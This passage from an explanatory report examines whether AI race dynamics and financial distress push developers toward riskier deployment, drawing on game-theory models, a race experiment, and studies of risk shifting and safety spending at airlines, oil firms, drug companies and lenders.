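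As a simplified example, suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, then deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e and waiting is worth −e, so the laggard deploys if e is above one third. If its chance of winning were only 2% and the chance of disaster were still 10%, it would deploy only if e were above 0.83. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when losing would hurt it badly and it still has a decent chance of winning.

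In such a race, the danger can fall when the laggard catches up, because it can then deploy a version it understands better. In a less hostile race, or one where the laggard has little chance, the danger rises as the laggard catches up, because until then it prefers to wait. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Making a technology slightly safer can backfire in this model. In one set of calculations with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back. Lowering the risk per attempt from 18% to 16% could therefore lead the laggard to deploy its most powerful version too, making an eventual disaster more likely.

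The model is about states, but two of its extensions make it more relevant to companies. Its main results still hold with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms mainly the racer that caused it. For a company, e would measure how much it loses when a rival wins. This is low for a developer that could still do well as the second-best supplier, and high for one that would lose its investors and customers. A company with no other business is more likely to have a high e.

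### When holding back offers no protection

In liability theory, a developer neglects large harms because it has too little money to pay for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) found that developers may also neglect a harm they would bear in full if they expect a rival to expose them to it anyway.

Tan's model has two players. A successful system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that lowers each player's payoff by D. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both players, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first or second. A player prefers to go first whenever πV is larger than I.

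For example, suppose V is $400bn, I is $100bn, π is 90% and D is $5tn. The expected payoff from going first is $360bn − $500bn − $100bn, a loss of $240bn. Letting the rival go first means an expected loss of $500bn. Each player therefore deploys, though both would be better off if neither did. Tan called the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". If D were $10tn, both payoffs would fall by another $500bn and each player would still deploy.

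The cancellation depends on the player believing that its rival will deploy soon and just as dangerously. If holding back had even a modest chance of making the rival hold back too, a larger D would again be a reason for caution. But if the player thought its own system was safer, a larger D would make it more eager to deploy first. For example, if it believed that its rival's system had only an 80% chance of being safe, deploying first would spare it another $500bn of expected loss.

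Tan considered making the first player deposit money that it would forfeit if its system proved unsafe. In the example, going first is worth $260bn more than going second, so a deposit with a 10% chance of forfeiture would have to exceed $2.6tn to deter the player from going first. To delay deployment until the two players' combined gains exceeded their combined losses, the deposit would have to be $10tn, twice the cost of global ruin (D). Tan conceded that nobody could post that much, but argued that smaller deposits would still help. A deposit of D would be enough to close the suicide region as Tan defined it, and the second D accounts for the harm to the rival.

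In Tan's equations, the player loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, but under the rule he describes in words, a player who deploys without independent safety certification loses it whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, a deposit of just over $260bn would be enough in the example. That is a tenth of the other figure, though still more than Anthropic's cash after its share sale. Certification could therefore make a deposit much more practical, if the certifier can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

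### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

These models assume that people calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited volunteers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

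The winner got a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. Each round also paid a few pence, with more for unsafe moves. A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of a setback.

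Players could earn much more by taking a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always played safe would tie and earn about £1.18 each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, and the winner could expect about £1.99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose the unsafe option, but found no significant relationship.

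The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. That group chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, significantly more than the others. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the reported averages are clear.) The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers recruited the groups at different times and the groups differed. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

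The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory regressions that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A positive coefficient in the table means that the factor made an unsafe move more likely.

| Regression | Opponent's last move was unsafe | Each step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
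| Simple, allowing for player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions, allowing for player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model, also with interactions | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The regressions with interactions let the effect of each factor depend on the others, so their coefficients for race position apply only when both players had just played safe. In that situation, a coefficient of −0.296 means that a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe would have about a 57% chance if one step further behind. But the sign reverses after a player's own unsafe move, and players who were ahead became slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The effect of falling behind is therefore barely significant, and only in one regression and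 one situation.

Players' positions in the race are also hard to interpret because they depend on the players' own earlier moves. Someone who likes unsafe moves will tend to be ahead, which may explain the positive coefficients in the simple regressions.

The evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger. In the fourth regression, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe would have about a 65% chance if the opponent had played unsafe. The coefficient for the opponent's move is positive in every regression, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level in the preregistered model. That model allows for some pairs being more inclined to play unsafe throughout, which may explain part of the apparent copying. Fernández Domingos and Han warned against reading the associations as causal.

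The experiment gives moderate evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals and weak evidence that falling behind causes it. It also can't show whether someone who is behind would endanger third parties, because all the risk fell on the players.

### When other people bear the loss

Other experiments have varied who bears the loss when a risk goes wrong. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (2013), German students started each round with €1.50 and might lose €1. They could spend up to 50 cents on prevention, and each cent lowered the chance of the loss by two percentage points. Students bore their own losses in full in one version, while in another, groups of four split every loss equally, so three quarters of a student's loss fell on the others.

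A student who bore the whole loss saved two cents on average for each cent spent on prevention, so a student who cared only about their own average earnings should have spent the full 50 cents. In the group, each cent spent on prevention saved the student who spent it only half a cent, so the same student should have spent nothing. Students actually spent more than 25 cents on average in both versions. Limited liability made them less careful, but by less than half as much as the theory predicted.

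Over ten rounds, however, the students in groups gradually became less careful. They also had reasons for restraint that a company may lack. The same four people stayed together, each was exposed to the others' carelessness, and everyone could see the group's total losses. An AI developer has no such relationship with the victims of a cyberattack.

Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) found in experiments that limited liability made people accept more investment risk without making them more optimistic.

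Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) reported in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* that people invested more in the same opportunity, and were more confident that it would succeed, when its failure could harm others. Their explanation is that people wanted to take the risk without feeling bad about it, so they convinced themselves that it would turn out well. But the Berlin School of Economics, summarizing this line of work, noted that under some conditions participants invested less when failure would hurt someone else.

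If executives deceive themselves in this way, asking whether they sincerely believe a release is safe won't reveal much. An assessment by someone who gains nothing from the release would be more informative.

### From a £2 prize to a company

Experiments like these are a good way to show that a motive can change behaviour when everything else stays the same. The participants had no lenders, so debt can't explain their choices in the race. But we can learn almost nothing about AI developers from the size of the effects, because the founder of a failed developer could lose a fortune and their life's work, while a player who suffered a setback lost a couple of pounds and kept a fixed fee of £2.

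Companies also decide differently from individuals. A proposal to skip a safety test may have to get past a safety team, a chief executive and a board. Staff can object or resign, and lenders may have a say. Any of them could stop a decision that an individual would make on impulse in two minutes. But they could also all want to skip the test, for instance if most of them own shares whose value depends on keeping up with a rival. So it isn't obvious that a company would be more cautious than a volunteer.

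Unlike players in the race, a company can also merge, raise money, hire people or settle for a smaller market, and it has a reputation to protect afterwards. But a real race can go on for years, which gives careless habits time to spread between companies. The experiments make it plausible that rivalry and limited liability lead to more risk taking, but we need evidence from real companies to know how much more.

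### Being behind and being short of money

A developer can be behind its rivals and still have plenty of cash, especially if it belongs to a large technology company. It can also have the best model and be short of money, because it has promised to buy more computing capacity than its customers will pay for.

Falling behind and running short of money often coincide because each can cause the other. A developer with a weaker model loses customers, and investors then offer it worse terms. A developer that is short of money can't afford as much computing capacity, so its next model may be weaker. So when a struggling company rushes a release, it may be hard to tell which problem led to the decision.

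A shortage of money can also make a laggard deploy when it would otherwise have waited. Take the laggard from the earlier example, with e equal to 0.5, and suppose that waiting would now give it a 40% chance of catching up and winning safely. Waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying at once is worth −0.45, so it waits. If its money will run out before it can catch up, waiting means certain defeat, which is worth −0.5, so it prefers to deploy despite a 10% chance of disaster.

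New funding would make this developer patient again, because time would help it. But a developer that expects to lose however long it waits would have the same reason to gamble even if it had plenty of money.

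## Do distressed companies in other industries make riskier investments?

Studies of real companies have found conflicting results on whether distress leads to riskier investment. They all measure financial risk, so they can help predict whether a developer would gamble its reserves on a training run, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would release a dangerous model.

The question is hard to answer because distressed companies differ from healthy ones in many ways, any of which might explain why they invest differently. Company accounts also rarely show how risky a project looked when managers chose it. The most convincing studies look at an industry where safe and risky investments are easy to tell apart, and use an outside event that pushed some companies towards distress.

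### Industrial firms that took more risk

A healthy company usually postpones investment when the outlook is very uncertain, because it will know more later. The owners of a distressed company may prefer to invest at such times, because their stake, like an option, gains value from uncertainty. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found this pattern in 40 years of data. Distressed firms invested more when volatility was high, and their investments in uncertain times created less value.

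The loss of value matters because a company with unusually good opportunities might also invest more in volatile times. But Eisdorfer inferred the motive from how much firms invested and how well those investments turned out, and did not directly observe whether firms picked the riskier of two projects. Volatility also tends to rise in recessions and financial crises, which affect distressed firms in other ways.

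*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) examines how industrial firms invested after hurricanes, which can damage a firm's finances whatever its managers had planned. It found that moderately distressed firms moved investment into riskier and less valuable parts of their business. These firms then failed unusually often, although the storms themselves may have caused some of the failures.

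Highly distressed firms did not make the same move, because they had already broken covenants and their creditors used the resulting rights to stop them. Covenants are promises in a loan agreement that give the lender rights when the borrower crosses a stated limit. This study suggests that owners may lose the power to gamble as they get closer to failure, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they will gamble more.

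### A mortgage lender that changed its product

New Century Financial, an American company that specialized in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit), went bankrupt in early 2007. It is the closest known case of a failing company changing its products to take more risk.

In the spring of 2004 the US central bank tightened monetary policy, which hurt the large portfolio of loans that New Century held as an investment. *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2011) uses records of individual loans to show that New Century then began issuing huge numbers of interest-only loans, on which borrowers at first repay none of the amount borrowed. According to the paper's preliminary 2010 version, these loans went to households with high incomes and good credit scores. Someone who checked only the borrowers' quality could therefore have concluded that New Century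 was becoming more careful.

Landier and colleagues found that interest-only loans were riskier than standard ones and that their returns depended more on house prices. The risk came from the terms of the loan. On a standard 30-year loan of $300,000 at 7%, a borrower pays about $2,000 a month and has repaid nearly $18,000 of the principal after five years. With an interest-only loan, the borrower pays $1,750 a month and still owes the full $300,000. The borrower can sell or take out a new loan if house prices have risen by then, but may owe more than the house is worth if prices have fallen.

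This dependence made the loans attractive to a lender in trouble. Suppose house prices are equally likely to rise or fall. If they rise, a lender will have $1bn more than it owes, and if they fall, it will owe $1bn more than it has. It can make standard loans that earn $100m either way, or interest-only loans that earn $150m if prices rise and lose $150m if they fall. The interest-only loans earn nothing on average. But the owners get nothing if prices fall, whichever loans they choose, so they prefer the interest-only loans, which leave them with $1.15bn instead of $1.1bn if prices rise.

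A distressed company has reason to favour projects that do well in the circumstances in which it would survive anyway. Landier and colleagues found that New Century's new loans were of this kind. An AI developer might, for example, sign a long contract for computing capacity that is profitable only if demand for AI keeps growing very fast. If the developer would fail without that growth, its owners have little to lose by signing.

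This study covers a single company, and there are other explanations for what it did. Rising interest rates may have made borrowers keener on low monthly payments, and a healthy lender might have met that demand too. William Black, a former financial regulator, made a more basic objection in *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst* (2015), arguing that New Century was an accounting fraud and that economists were wrong to describe it as gambling. In this kind of fraud, executives make bad loans because they immediately produce fees and reported profits, and the executives can get rich even if the company collapses.

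The change came soon after the shock of 2004, which fits the gambling explanation quite well. But loan records can't show what the executives wanted, and they may have had both motives. Even if Black is right, the case is relevant to AI developers, because an executive who can sell shares or collect a bonus soon after a launch might rush the launch even when the gamble is bad for the owners.

Esty (1997) also reported risk shifting at American savings institutions. *When Do Firms Risk Shift?* (Denes, 2017) described this research as case-based. The government insures these institutions' deposits, so depositors have little reason to withdraw their money when managers take bigger risks. Black disputes this evidence too, saying that investigations of failed savings institutions had refuted the gambling explanation by 1984.

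### Industrial firms that became more cautious

Andrade and Kaplan (1998) studied 31 companies that had taken on a lot of debt in the 1980s and later became distressed. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) reports that the study found no sign that these companies made large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions. The sample is small, and these companies were in trouble mainly because of their debts. Many had sound businesses. An AI developer would more likely become distressed because its business was disappointing, which would leave its owners with less to protect.

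Rauh (2009) studied how companies invest their employees' pension funds. In the United States, a federal insurer takes over many underfunded pension plans when the employer goes bankrupt, so a failing company has a reason to gamble with the fund. Rauh found that companies instead took less risk as their finances got worse. However, a company may have to pay more into a pension fund that loses money, which gives a company short of cash a good reason to avoid losses. The managers of an AI training run would face no such rule.

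The most detailed evidence comes from Gilje's study of 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. These companies report how much they spend on exploratory wells, which they drill to find new oil or gas, and on development wells, which they drill where they know it exists. About 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells. But in 13% of cases, a company's discoveries in a year were worth at least ten times what it had spent on exploration.

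On average, companies spent 32% of their investment budgets on exploration. When a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, that share was about a fifth lower, at roughly 25%. It was also about a quarter lower in the year before a bankruptcy, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

These figures alone don't show that debt made companies cautious, because a company that already planned to explore less might have felt safer borrowing more. Gilje therefore used the unexpected collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, for example, traders expected oil to cost $94 a barrel in December, but it cost $41. Gas prices fell much less, so companies with similar debts before the collapse suffered different losses, depending on how much of each fuel they owned.

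Gilje estimated that the average probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the hardest-hit group, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The hardest-hit companies then cut exploration's share of their budgets by about 24 percentage points relative to the others, equal to 75% of the average company's exploration share. Total investment was similar in both groups, so the hardest-hit companies had moved money from exploration to development.

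The cuts were concentrated among companies with more bank loans, debts that fell due sooner and stricter covenants. None of the covenants limited exploration directly. Companies did not get bank loans at random, so banks may not be the reason for the difference. Gilje kept these conclusions in the version published in 2016.

Gilje argued that oil and gas should be a good place to find gambling, because a well takes only a few months at most and one large discovery could rescue a company. This makes his result hard to dismiss. But a development well also brings in money more reliably, and perhaps sooner, so the companies may have been trying to raise cash quickly rather than to avoid risk.

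Later work on the same industry makes that explanation more plausible. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) used data on individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies. Companies with a lot of debt finished projects early, especially before renegotiating their debts, even though this lowered the projects' long-run returns. The paper concludes that owners probably wanted more valuable collateral (property that secures a loan) to show their lenders.

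Distressed oil companies thus seem to have drilled fewer wells that were unlikely to succeed and sped up the projects they were surest of. An AI developer that behaved the same way would postpone its largest training run and rush to release an existing model, perhaps before finishing its safety tests.

According to Gilje, finance chiefs surveyed by Graham and Harvey (2001) rated risk shifting the least important factor in deciding how long to borrow for and whether to issue convertible bonds. This is weak evidence about how distressed companies behave, because the executives were explaining how they choose their debt and may never have expected to be in a position where gambling would pay. Few executives would readily admit that they might gamble with their lenders' money, either.

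### Young drug companies with one product

Like an AI developer, a biotechnology company spends heavily on research for years before it knows whether it has a product, and it relies mainly on shareholders for money. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large established companies with young companies that had no drug on the market and usually only one or two in development.

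A small Phase I trial mainly tests a drug's safety. A company must then decide whether to pay for a larger Phase II trial, which also tests whether the drug works, and later for a very large Phase III trial. Guedj and Scharfstein suggested that the managers of young companies go on to the next trial too often, because they may lose their jobs or the value of their specialized knowledge if they stop.

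In their model, a Phase II trial costs I and has a probability p of success. Success is worth X, and abandoning the drug now would bring in A. Continuing makes financial sense if pX − I is at least A. A manager who gains b from continuing will do so if pX − I + b is at least A. Suppose the trial costs $20m, success is worth $100m and the abandoned drug could be sold for $5m. The trial is worth running only if the probability of success is at least 25%. If continuing is worth $15m to the manager, he will run the trial as long as that probability is at least 10%.

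A shortage of cash limits this behaviour. If the company has no cash, outside investors must provide the whole $20m, and even if they received the entire payoff, they would need a 20% chance of success to break even. If the company already has $10m, investors provide only the other $10m, so a 10% chance is enough. If it has $20m, the manager can make the investment without outside money.

The results fit this prediction. The figures for young companies with little cash follow from the totals that Guedj and Scharfstein reported.

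| | Established companies | Young companies with less than $30m in cash | Young companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |

Young companies with plenty of cash took three quarters of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs then reached Phase III in time. In their Phase II trials, tumours shrank in 4% of patients on average, compared with 12% in established companies' trials. The $30m cutoff is a little more than the average cost of a Phase II trial, about $24m.

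The young companies' drugs were no more novel on average than those of established companies, and the few that reached the market sold less. They brought in an average of $13m in their first year on sale, compared with $100m for established companies' drugs. So the young companies' drugs don't seem to have offered the much larger payoff that could make it reasonable to back a drug with poor odds.

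This study is therefore evidence about what managers do when they have money and only one project. Young companies that were short of money pushed fewer weak drugs forward than those with more cash. However, the groups are small, and the companies with more cash may have differed in other ways. A young company with $20m in the bank also may not be in distress if investors will give it more.

About 63% of the young companies' drugs had some kind of alliance, typically with a large drug company that paid for development in return for the right to sell the drug. Drugs with an alliance were about as likely to move into Phase II as those without one. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large partners, the cloud companies that invest in them, and the evidence from the drug industry gives little reason to expect such partners to cancel weak projects.

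AI developers depend less on a single project than these drug companies did. A developer still learns something from a disappointing model and can move most of the staff and chips to the next one. Managers should therefore find it easier to abandon a project. But a founder who has promised investors that larger models will be much better may find it very hard to cancel the next one.

Thakor and Lo (2020), in *Competition and R&D Financing*, studied drug companies after the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 US law that made it easier to sell generic drugs. Companies that did a lot of research responded to the extra competition by taking more risk, spending more on research relative to their existing products. They also held more cash and reduced their debt net of cash, which gave them more protection if the new products failed. AI developers have raised a lot of cash too, but they have already committed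 much of it to computing.

### Investment funds with an undemanding lender

Denes's own research is about venture capital funds, which pool investors' money to buy stakes in start-ups. Under an American government programme, such funds could borrow about two dollars for every dollar they invested. The government charged little more than its own ten-year borrowing rate, did not raise the rate if a fund got into trouble, and attached no covenants. If a fund with $20m from its investors and $40m from the government lost a third of the value of its assets, the investors' stake would be worth nothing.

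Denes matched 500 funds to 22,789 rounds of financing. He treated a fund as distressed once the government transferred it to the Office of Liquidation, usually because the fund had too little capital left. Funds still continued to invest for seven years on average after the transfer.

Distressed funds backed weaker start-ups, which were 26% more likely than average to be a high credit risk and had about 25% fewer patents. Once distressed, funds also became more likely to invest by buying shares, which gave them more to gain from a big success. None of these changes appeared in the two years before the transfer.

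A weak start-up is not necessarily a long shot, but Denes found that distressed funds mainly moved money towards riskier companies they already owned. That shift is hard to explain by promising start-ups avoiding funds in trouble. He also compared funds run by the same venture capital firm and found that only those with government loans took more risk when distressed. When distressed funds with publicly traded shares made risky investments, their share prices rose by 2.4% to 4.3%. The government lost an average of $2.5m to $8m on each distressed fund.

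This is probably the clearest evidence of risk shifting in these studies, because it shows owners gaining and the lender losing. But the fund is the one in distress, so it provides little evidence of how a start-up behaves when its own money runs out.

Start-ups that have raised money by selling shares rarely switch to borrowing. *Does Security Choice Matter in Venture Capital?* found that when start-ups did switch, their valuations fell by 40% on average afterwards, and they were 26% less likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. The researchers did not think debt caused the decline. They argued that debt helps to keep managers' and investors' interests aligned after bad news about a company. If an independent AI developer started borrowing heavily because investors no longer wanted its shares, this would be a sign that it was in trouble, but not that it was taking bigger risks.

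### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense once we look at who stood to lose from a gamble and whether they could prevent it.

| Companies | Who stood to lose | Could they intervene? | Risk in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas companies (Gilje) | Banks and other lenders | Yes, especially banks | Fell |
| Highly distressed firms after hurricanes (Aretz and colleagues) | Creditors | Yes, after broken covenants | No increase found |
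| Moderately distressed firms after hurricanes (Aretz and colleagues) | Creditors | Less easily | Rose |
| Venture capital funds (Denes) | US government | Hardly | Rose |
| Company pension funds (Rauh) | Federal insurer and pensioners | Only partly | Fell |

Rauh's pension funds are the exception. As in Denes's study, a distant government insurer stood to lose, but companies became more careful, probably because a company with a poorly funded pension plan soon has to pay for the plan's losses. So an absent lender isn't enough to make a company gamble; the company must also be able to leave the losses to someone else.

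Financial companies may gamble more readily than industrial ones for another reason. A mortgage lender can change the kind of loans it makes within weeks, whereas a manufacturer may need years to replace its factories. Denes suggested that the cost of such changes helps explain why earlier studies of large industrial firms found no gambling. That cost can't explain Gilje's result, because the oil companies changed their investments substantially and chose the safer wells. Gilje doubted that studies of banks and mortgage lenders apply to industrial firms, because governments are so involved in banking and mortgage markets.

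Closeness to failure explains less than the theory suggests. Oil companies explored less in the year before bankruptcy. The industrial firms that gambled after hurricanes were only moderately distressed. New Century changed its loans more than two years before it went bankrupt, and the funds in Denes's study usually had years left to invest. The companies that gambled all still had time and control over their money.

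### What this implies for an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have little ordinary debt, so no bank can restrain them as banks apparently restrained the oil companies. Their cloud and chip suppliers would lose a great deal if the developers failed, but a supplier that sees only a developer's payments and chip use may not know whether the model being trained is a sensible investment or a desperate gamble. The developers may therefore have more freedom to gamble than the average industrial firm.

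New investors are a stronger check, because a developer that needs more money for its next training run has to persuade them that the run is worthwhile, as the drug companies with little cash did. This check works only if investors can judge the project. Investors who are eager to own shares in any leading AI company may fund a weak project too. The check is also absent while a developer has enough cash to pay for the run itself.

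As theory suggests, the most dangerous combination is a large cash reserve and a worsening business. OpenAI would face this if its revenue grew much more slowly than forecast while it still had tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic would face it if demand levelled off before its largest computing bills came due. In either case, managers could still afford a very large training run and would have strong personal reasons to believe it would succeed.

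AI developers can also change direction quickly, because they can move chips from serving customers to training within days. In this respect they are more like New Century than a manufacturer. If a developer did gamble, outsiders might not notice until it had spent the money.

Developers still have less to gain from risk shifting than companies with heavy debts. Denes cites simulations by Parrino and Weisbach (1999), in which conflicts between owners and lenders were minor when debt was low but grew with the debt and the size of the project. AI developers have low debts and very large projects, so the conflict would become serious mainly if falling demand caused their computing commitments to have the same effect as debt.

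When a developer is about to negotiate with investors, a hurried launch seems more likely than a reckless training run. The oil companies that rushed their projects did so especially before renegotiating their debts, and a developer has a similar reason to show new revenue before selling shares. If financial pressure leads OpenAI to rush a product, a likely time is the months before its planned stock-market listing in 2027.

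## Do distressed companies spend less on safety?

A company can become more dangerous by postponing maintenance, training fewer people or shortening its tests, even if it starts no bold projects. Researchers have mostly found that companies under financial pressure have somewhat more accidents, injuries or product recalls, although some found no effect or the opposite.

Safety work is tempting to cut because it costs money now and its benefits come later. Suppose a programme costs $10m today and would prevent an average of $4m of losses in each of the next five years. A company that can borrow at 10% a year values those savings at about $15m today, so it pays for the programme. A company that can raise money only at 50% values them at about $7m and cancels it. If outsiders would bear half of the losses, even the first company would value its own savings at less than $8m and reject the programme.

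The benefits of safety spending are also hard to see. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) pointed out that serious accidents are rare, which makes the spending difficult to justify to investors. Companies generally don't track this spending, and much of it is staff time rather than equipment. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was very profitable at the time, so companies can make such cuts without being in distress.

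### Airlines with falling profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's accident rate depended on its previous year's operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). An accident could itself reduce profits, so using the earlier year's margin helps to show whether low profits came before accidents or after them.

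On average, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The result is slightly short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Bad management could make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, even if a lack of money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of consistently bad management, and the link between margins and accidents became stronger. Her estimates imply that when the margin fell by five percentage points, accidents rose by about 15% at small airlines and 9% at medium-sized ones, with no clear change at large ones. This is good evidence against consistently bad management as the explanation. But an airline's management could also have got worse over time,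 hurting first its profits and then its safety.

Her data on incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, show a sharper difference between small and large airlines. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, perhaps because they reported them more fully.

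Rose couldn't tell whether less profitable airlines lacked the cash for safety, had less to lose from an accident, or cared less about their reputation. Small airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) reported more incidents, which is hard to explain if a lack of cash was the problem. Dionne and colleagues (1997), cited by Cohn and Wardlaw, found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. That fits the theory that owners become careless once they have nothing left to lose.

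Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines' service also got worse when they were in financial distress, as measured by mishandled baggage and late flights. The study tried to allow for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial problems. Bankruptcy had a different effect. A US bankruptcy court usually suspends payments on old debts, so a bankrupt airline may have more cash for its operations than one still trying to avoid bankruptcy. Mishandled bags don't endanger anyone, but passengers notice them at once. If distressed airlines let even baggage handling slip, they may be at least as willing to cut things that passengers can't see.

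### Sudden gains and losses of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw made the best attempt to separate a shortage of money from bad management. They matched official injury records from individual American workplaces with the owning companies' accounts from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for a day or more were higher by 6.5%. These effects are larger than existing estimates of the change in injuries after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

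These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time, but they could still have other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company might borrow heavily and also have many inexperienced workers. The evidence on cash was weaker. Workplaces owned by companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace over time.

They therefore studied three events that managers hadn't caused: a temporary US tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. For each event, they compared companies that gained or lost cash with similar companies that didn't. If injuries fell by 10% at companies that gained cash and by 4% at the others, for instance, they would attribute six percentage points of the fall to the cash.

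The results implied that a typical increase in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. The effects tended to be larger at companies with a lot of debt. Bad management might explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all three, because the three events affected largely different companies. The tax break probably provides the most convincing evidence, because it gave companies cash without changing the demand for their products. A financial crisis, by contrast, also changes how much people work and whom companies employ.

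*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) used a similar method to study product recalls. It found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. Two of its tests used events that reduced cash flow across a whole industry, which individual managers could hardly have caused. Recalls are a less reliable measure of safety than injuries, because a company may have some choice about whether and when to issue one. But a company short of cash would probably try to avoid an expensive recall, so the effect on product safety may be larger than the effect on recalls.

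Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw criticized this study for its small sample and for not comparing companies with themselves over time. They also argued that companies can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. This objection is especially relevant to AI, because a developer could meet every formal requirement and still test less thoroughly than before.

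Lenders who step in to protect their money can make workplaces more dangerous. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries and illnesses increased after companies broke loan covenants and their creditors gained influence, and attributed this to pressure to cut costs. In the studies of risky investment, such creditors seemed to stop companies from making risky investments. Strict lenders might therefore stop an AI developer from betting its reserves on a training run, but also push it to spend less on testing.

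### Debt, targets and short-term pressure

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought American companies that had been listed on a stock exchange. One might expect injuries to rise, because these firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money. Injury rates dropped by 11% to 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. The companies also committed fewer safety violations.

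In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no such fall at companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results. This is only weak evidence against the findings on distress, because the buyers choose which companies to buy, often replace the managers and may have money to invest. But it shows that heavy borrowing doesn't always make a workplace less safe.

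*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* followed 56,000 Dutch employees and found no evidence that buyouts damaged their health. Many lost income or their jobs, and those in poor health lost the most. But health depends on many things besides safety at work, so this result is weak evidence about whether the new owners cut safety spending.

Other evidence also suggests that pressure to meet a target can matter more than a shortage of money. Caskey and Ozel found that companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely, according to a summary by the public-health blog The Pump Handle. Managers just short of a target can reach it with a small cut, while managers far below it gain little from trying.

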